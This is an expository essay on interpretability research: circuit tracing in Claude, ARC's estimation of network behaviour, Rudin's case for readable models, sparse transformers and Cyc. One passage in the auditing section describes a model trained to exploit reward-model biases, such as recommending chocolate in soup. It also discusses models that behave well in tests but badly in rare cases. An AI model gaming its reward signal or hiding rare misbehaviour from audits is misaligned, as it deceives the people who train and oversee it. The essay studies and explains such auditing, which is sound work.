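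The replacement is a rough copy. The best replacement for a smaller 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as that model 50% of the time, on tokens that the model got right with less than 80% confidence.

The researchers then choose a prompt, run the original model on it and record the gap between what the MLPs produced and what the features produced. They add each gap back as an "error node", a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values the original model used. With these corrections the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes

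contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

A feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It computes how much each node influences the output, directly and indirectly, and deletes the least influential nodes. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles. The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to change features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

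### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow when "Dallas" and "capital" occur together.

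In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" contributed to a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming group both fed a third group, which promotes the word "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was operating alongside the two-step route.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting each one to a negative multiple of its normal value. They found the California features for the swap by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

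| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and Texas features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

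The swap is the most persuasive of these because the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", but a middle step that represents the state can. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this circuit. Arora and colleagues changed the answer to the same kind of question by adjusting a few neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on transcoders.

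### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Each graph covers a single token, so at that pace a 300-token reply would take 300 to 600 hours even if every graph worked.

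Error nodes are one reason for failure. Ameisen and colleagues present one graph of the 18-layer model as representative. In that graph, features and prompt tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest began at error nodes. The second figure is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input is accounted for at each of two steps, only 64% is accounted for across both.

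Computation is harder to trace on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and mixed up the capitals in a request for password-stealing software, and Claude refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what in the request led to the refusal.

Freezing the attention patterns causes a different kind of failure. In one example, Claude was asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". That is true but useless, because it leaves out how the model picked 1945. The selection happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

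Graphs also leave out inactive features. When only one input of the toy network is on, B's activation is zero, so the graph omits B and would look the same whatever B's weight was. This is a problem for a circuit in Claude in which features for being unable to answer a question are active by default and features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain an invented answer, researchers have to explain why the "unable to answer" features were inactive, and they have to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features to look at.

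### Convincing explanations that fail

A graph with few error nodes can still describe the wrong mechanism, since the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the original model works the way it describes. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on others. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the two had changed in similar directions one layer later. But the discrepancies grew with each further layer, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong.

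Interventions on named groups of features, like those in the Dallas example, are a less strict test. They usually change many features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

An explanation also has to outperform a null model, which carries little or no real information about the mechanism. Heap and colleagues used scrambled networks as the null model for feature descriptions, and many descriptions failed to outperform it. Attribution graphs did better, though against a modest baseline. Their influence scores predicted the effect of removing a feature from the model considerably better than the strength of the feature's activation did.

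Anthropic's researchers found a mistake in their own work on addition by testing new inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 through parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. While reading example texts, the researchers had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", which looked right because a 5 kept coming next in those texts. They then examined features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that this one responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. A sum such as 32 + 43 would have exposed the error, because it ends in 5 but adds a final 2 and a final 3.

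Algebra could have ruled out part of the wrong account. Suppose a feature adds a signal from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is positive. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature can't be active only when the sum is 5. For the same reason, a single neuron can't compute "exactly one". The model needs an intermediate step, and the "6 and 9" feature is part of it.

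Even the corrected account does not perfectly predict the model's answers. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes on addition, where every case can be checked, and they expect labels for vague concepts such as shades of refusal to be much worse.

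Researchers have similarly misjudged attention heads, the units that carry out attention. One head appeared to continue ordered sequences when researchers tested it on examples made to test for that behaviour, but on general text it also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a head Anthropic had earlier studied for its role in tracking the width of a line also has several distinct behaviours. They conclude that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does across all text.

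### Networks small enough to explain completely

Researchers have tried to explain completely how small networks do tasks such as modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems aligned with what people intend, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (learned numbers). Its purpose is to help find out where such explanations stop being possible.

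The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, and reports the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. After studying it, ARC's researchers built a version by hand that is always right. In this version, the two hidden neurons hold ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) after reading *x*, so the first minus the second is *x*. After reading *y*, they hold ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*). The output for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or *y* − *x*, the output for the second position is *x* − *y*, and the larger output gives the answer. With 3 and 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the outputs are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

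The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their values are less regular. Its behaviour divides into six regions, depending on the two inputs. In four of them, the irregularities can't change the answer. In the other two, the network gives *x* and *y* almost equal weight, to within about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when *x* and *y* are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

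ARC has an unusually strict test for whether this counts as full understanding. It adds up the luck the explanation relied on, in bits, where one bit is a check that had an even chance of coming out either way. Checking the signs and sizes of weights added 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions added 4, and the near-equality in the other two added about 22. The total of about 40 plausibly matches how much selection training needed to find this network, so little is left unexplained. An explanation that only listed every region of a deep network would fail, because the list would need far more bits than the weights contain.

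ARC thinks it has a more or less full explanation of a network with 32 parameters and three input numbers, but it doesn't have one for a network with 432 parameters and ten input numbers. The researchers worked out 5 of the larger network's 16 hidden neurons. One of them roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate out. The researchers used these findings to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, against 95.3% for the trained one, but they still can't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights. Language models can easily do the task this network was trained on, so fully explaining one would require solving this problem or a similar one.

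### Estimating behaviour without a readable account

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a program that takes a network's weights and calculates how the network will behave, such as how often it will fail, without running it on sample inputs. ARC doesn't require a person to be able to follow the explanation. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls such estimates mechanistic but acknowledges that the word has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Ordinary testing relies on that assumption, which would be false for a model that behaves well in every test but badly in some rare situation.

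The calculation is short for a single neuron. If the neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is the ReLU of that input, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from averaging 100 random trials would typically be off by about 0.06.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to deep networks with random weights. Its program computes a summary of each layer's activations from the summary of the previous layer. The summary contains each neuron's mean, how pairs of neurons vary together and, in more detailed versions, higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. The program updates the summary with a known formula for each grid of weights and an approximation for each ReLU step. The means at the last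 layer are its estimate of the network's expected output.

In networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the programs had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The programs often take longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised them for real hardware.

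The results on rare events matter more for safety. A test with 5,695 samples has about a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in 570,000 trials. With about the same amount of arithmetic, ARC's program estimated probabilities that small with a typical error under 30%. If this worked on real models, developers could train them to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in testing.

In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited outsiders to improve the estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest started with networks of eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own programs had begun to lose.

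All these networks are random, so they have learned nothing. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. Training creates patterns that a summary built around bell curves will miss. ARC hopes to watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator. ARC's earlier post *Competing with sampling* described some progress on trained networks with two layers, but as of June 2026 the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. Its methods also work best when the inputs follow a known formula, and what people type into a chatbot does not.

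In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, writes that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time. For now, he writes, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem is to run it and count.

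### What an audit of a large model could miss

Attribution graphs have spread beyond Anthropic, mostly to modest-sized models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied them to a 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images, though human experts worked out the final circuits. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label and group the features, which could remove much of the labour. Its main test covered only 15 graphs from one model, and the grouping ignored each feature's position in the network. Cammarata reports on models with trillions of weights, but his estimates are about what individual neurons do, not about traced computations.

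Automation would produce more graphs, but each would still describe one token of one prompt. A general account has to come from the weights, which are the same for every prompt but harder to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so a large weight can connect two unrelated features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections among the strongest links of a feature that promotes names of games. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) went back to a one-layer transformer to study these accidental weights, because nobody had yet been able to point to specific examples in a trained transformer.

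Tracing is therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed weakly to that answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". The researchers knew beforehand what the model had been trained to do, but they discovered that these features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject.

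An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would then lower that chance to 7.7%. The 25% figure comes from the success rate on prompts, and the rate for a mechanism that rarely operates could be far lower.

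## What it costs to build models that people can read

Tracing and auditing start with a network trained without regard to whether people could read it. Engineers can instead restrict a model's form from the outset so that a person can follow its calculation. In experiments, this restriction had no measurable drawback on some tables of data, despite the usual assumption that such a model must be less accurate. For a language model, it increased the computing needed at least a hundredfold.

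### The case against explaining black boxes

The best-known attack on this assumption comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable model with the same outputs, so nobody would need the black box. Any explanation kept alongside a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users usually can't tell which. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten.

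An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produced them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, without using race. Race is correlated with both in the available data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well and still be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores and concluded that they depended on race.

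Her argument applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement about a black box, such as "this score ignores postcodes", can be exactly true without replacing the model.

Rudin also rejected the idea that readable models have to be less accurate. When data come as a table with meaningful columns, she wrote, deep networks often do no better than much simpler models such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. She criticised a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rose but wasn't based on any data. In her own work on failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and fixing them. A readable model can therefore help improve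 accuracy when the data are messy and someone has time to clean them.

### Three rules and 130 factors

Rudin's main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop, produced the list from records in Broward County, Florida. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction.

| Order | Person | Prediction |
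|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | Anyone with more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| – | Everyone else | No arrest |

According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, and the two have similar false positive and false negative rates on the Broward County data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with only the three entries the rules need.

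The rules are crude, since their prediction for a man with no record changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his twenty-first birthday. But a defendant's lawyer can see this and object, and a judge can see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

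With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of them at once. It found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than people sometimes suppose, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. So the example shows that keeping the model secret didn't make it more accurate. Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning also predicted re-arrest about as well as interpretable models did, but this may be partly because nothing predicts re-arrest very well.

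### Why a simple model may be among the best

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The organisers didn't expect that anyone could build an interpretable model for the task, so they told entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each part of the input, so it needed no second model to explain it. The entry won the FICO Recognition Prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes on FICO's data.

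Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a dataset is within a chosen margin of the best. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set can be large because data are finite and noisy. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers and it gets 70% right. Chance alone typically shifts that figure by about 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the model from one that scores 69%. Columns in the data can also carry overlapping information. Missed payments and a high balance often go together, so one model can rely on the first and another on the second.

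If many models make different predictions but perform nearly equally well, a simple function can probably approximate at least one of them closely enough to perform nearly as well itself. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or make one easy to find. The reasoning is also weaker where the data contain an intricate pattern and little noise, because simple models may then perform much worse than the best ones.

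### Two columns in a heart survey

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) fits Rudin's account well. It compared how well ten models could identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can see from the age curve how many points each year adds.

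The study scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had a heart attack above a randomly chosen person who hadn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (many decision trees combined) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
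| TabICL (neural network for tables) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The two inputs were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often come after the heart attack the model is meant to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, while replacing EBM with the best black box raised the score by 0.001. EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, and TabICL took 19 minutes. The predictions of TabICL and TabPFN v2, another network of the same kind, correlated with EBM's at only 0.83, so models of nearly equal accuracy gave the same individuals different predictions, as one would expect from a large Rashomon set.

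Being able to read the model also helped to show why EBM, at the chosen threshold, caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term that involved sex, but a gap of about four percentage points remained because other inputs carried related information. Adding a correction for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well, and this can be done with a black box, so the researchers didn't need a readable model to narrow the gap.

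### Where complex models win on tables

Results across many datasets are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that rates methods by Elo, as in chess, with a standard random forest (a collection of decision trees) fixed at 1,000. At first, neural networks had little advantage over combinations of decision trees, with the best network scoring 1,569 and LightGBM, a popular tree method, scoring 1,532.

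Tabular foundation models have since opened a gap. Developers first train a transformer on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user then supplies a real table with some known answers, and the network fills in the rest without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, scored 1,866 on the benchmark, compared with 1,631 for the version released four months earlier. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 99 methods, including the readable ones, on the benchmark's 51 datasets.

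| Method | Elo | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabAbax (neural, ranked 11th) | 1,676 | 11.1% |

A method rated *d* Elo points above another has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) against it. LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabAbax should beat EBM on about 92%. On the 13 datasets that involve predicting a number, the leading method scored 2,395 and EBM scored 1,150.

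Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that always lost narrowly would still get a very low score. The last column is more useful for judging the performance gap. If "error" means the distance from a perfect AUROC, a 20.6% reduction would raise a score of 0.843 to about 0.875. That difference might matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank. The 20.6% figure is an average, and the gap is larger on some datasets and absent on others.

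The heart study's two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2, are rated 1,303 and 1,246 in Cheng and colleagues' list, about the same as EBM. The study therefore didn't test EBM against the strongest neural models of 2026. Those models might do better on the survey, although CatBoost, which usually beats EBM, gained almost nothing over EBM there.

The performance gap may narrow if people accept models that are only partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of a tabular foundation model with a formula that makes each prediction a weighted average of known answers. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision. The model performed on par with existing ones on 55 datasets. But a network still computes the weights, so the officer can see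 which borrowers the model treated as similar but not why.

Readable models can also take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be as compact as possible took significantly longer to train. No method was reliably best on classification tasks, so a careful user has to try several. Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box for an important decision should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This is sensible because the accuracy gap varies enough between datasets that a hospital can't use a general ranking to predict how much accuracy it would lose on its own records. The requirement would also put some pressure on companies that profit from keeping their models secret.

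### Pictures and prototypes

Readability has to mean something else for images, because a short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless for recognising a bird. In Rudin's example, a network selects parts of its training pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely each part of a new photograph resembles each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species.

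Rudin reports that these networks were approximately as accurate as the ordinary ones from which researchers had derived them, though harder to train. The prototypes are part of the calculation, which isn't true of many post-hoc explanations of images. A heat map, for example, can highlight the same pixels whether the network answers "husky" or "flute". But the layers that compute similarity are still an ordinary deep network, so a user can see that the bird's throat matched a prototype without knowing whether colour, texture or lighting made it match. For images, then, making the last step readable seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, but it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost by making the whole calculation readable.

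### Setting most of a language model's weights to zero

Attempts to make language models readable began with small changes to their design. In 2022 Anthropic's SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could easily interpret from 35% to 60%, but it may have hidden other features in the smaller activations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons, as happens in superposition.

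Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone. They gave every node (a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers) a switch that could freeze it at its average activation. An optimiser then froze as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They measured interpretability by the number of connections left and capability by the model's loss on ordinary code. At comparable capability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

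One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

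Disabling only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace them.

Another circuit shows how such detail can help researchers predict a model's mistakes. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tested this, the model closed nested lists as though they were flat. The sparse model also led them to the same fault in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

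Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying full grids of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights prevent them from working that way. If training a dense model cost $100 million, training a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had chosen tasks that seemed simple.

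Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights eased the trade-off, improving both capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A sparse model might therefore help researchers understand one narrow behaviour of a dense model, using far less compute than replacing the dense model would take.

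Small circuits for chosen tasks don't make the rest of the model readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary language model. In a closer comparison between two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short rule that works. Even a successful rule describes only when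 a weight matters, and someone would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

### A language model with labelled concepts

A company called Guide Labs took a less expensive approach. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights that can trace each word it produces to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. A mostly standard transformer processes the text, and an extra module then rewrites the result as a sum of concepts before the model chooses a token:

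score of a token = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned about three times as many unlabelled ones. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any token. Their contributions sum exactly, so users can see how much each concept added. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

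About 88% of the total contribution goes through the concepts, including the unlabelled ones. The other 12% comes from the remainder, which nobody has interpreted. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder but kept it because the system lost too much ability without it. The link to training data is also weaker than the announcement suggests. The system retrieves passages that resemble the output, but Madsen and colleagues say this doesn't show which passages caused it.

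Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the mean of six open models of similar size, whose averages ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, so readability doesn't account for the whole gap. Steerling's first training schedule was also poor, and a short additional run with a different schedule raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 30% to 42%. All six other models are far behind the leading models of 2026, so even matching them wouldn't show that the method works at the frontier.

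Madsen and colleagues compared small models that differed only in the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing, and concluded that the module worsens prediction by a small amount that doesn't grow with model size. But the module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it burdens the smallest models most and makes progress with size look faster than it is. The fitted curves also imply that with unlimited training, models with the module would predict better than those without it, which is hard to believe because the module restricts them. Madsen and colleagues report no version of Steerling-8B without the module, so nobody knows how much readability worsened its predictions.

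A forum thread about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the further worry that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum resolves part of this worry, because the concepts do change the scores. But a concept labelled "legal language" could also carry other information, and the transformer that determines when it activates is as hard to read as any other.

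### How much of the model becomes readable

These models differ in how much of them a person can understand. A person can follow all of the re-arrest rules and inspect every curve in an EBM. The prototype networks, the table model from Miftachov and colleagues, and Steerling-8B each have a readable final step on top of a deep network, so their small losses are not evidence that a fully readable model would be almost as good.

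For tables with meaningful columns, fully readable models often perform as well as black boxes or nearly as well, so anyone selling a black box should have to show that it does meaningfully better. On some tables, the new neural models have a real advantage, and a buyer could reasonably want one. For language, the only approach covered here that exposes individual steps throughout the network requires at least 100 times as much computing, and it has so far worked only on small models and simple tasks. Nobody has built a readable language model with the abilities of today's best, so what one would require has not been measured.

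## Why deep learning displaced other approaches

The belief that nothing can replace neural networks rests mainly on history. For decades, researchers tried to build broad intelligence from explicit rules that a person could read, but those systems fell far behind neural networks.

### Writing common sense by hand

In the 1970s and 1980s, the most successful practical AI programs were expert systems, which apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used about 600 rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Rules could match experts within a narrow field, but a program had no knowledge of anything outside it. The computer scientist Doug Lenat gave the example of a medical program that diagnoses measles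 when given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots.

Lenat thought such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down as rules. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. By 1995, after a hundred person-years of work, Cyc had about a million of these handwritten rules.

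*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc reasons with rules. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that the achievements of loved ones make people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person probably is. Unlike any large neural network, it can then print every step of its reasoning in stilted English and give the origin of each rule.

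Writing rules by hand is difficult because nearly every rule is true only by default. Cyc's staff generalised "a horse has one head" to anything that has a head, and then had to allow for hydras and two-headed births. Even the rule that everyone has a mother older than themselves needs an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Some exceptions have exceptions of their own. A person had to check each new rule and decide in which contexts it held. Hiring more people didn't solve this, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

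Rules that are usually true also make long arguments unreliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the risk and say Cyc often produced arguments of that length.

Cyc's general method of reasoning was also far too slow. It timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. By 2023 Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked experts how they avoided the slow reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on their answers. People therefore had to supply both Cyc's knowledge and much of its skill in using it.

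Around 1990, Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for practical use after 31 years. Liu writes in *Cyc* that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, kept the system closed, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this as a possible reason for its lukewarm reception outside the company. Lenat wrote in 1995 that experience would settle whether AI needed Cyc, and *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* treats the question as still open thirty years later.

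Cyc's developers planned for it to learn by itself in the 1990s, but people were still writing its rules decades later. This is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against explicit rules in general, because a computer might find the rules instead.

### The image contest of 2012

Neural networks had their breakthrough in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to choose the right label for a picture from 1,000 categories, and each program had five guesses. ImageNet published these error rates:

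| Entry | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training pictures | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with only the supplied pictures | 16.4% |
| ISI, the runner-up | 26.2% |

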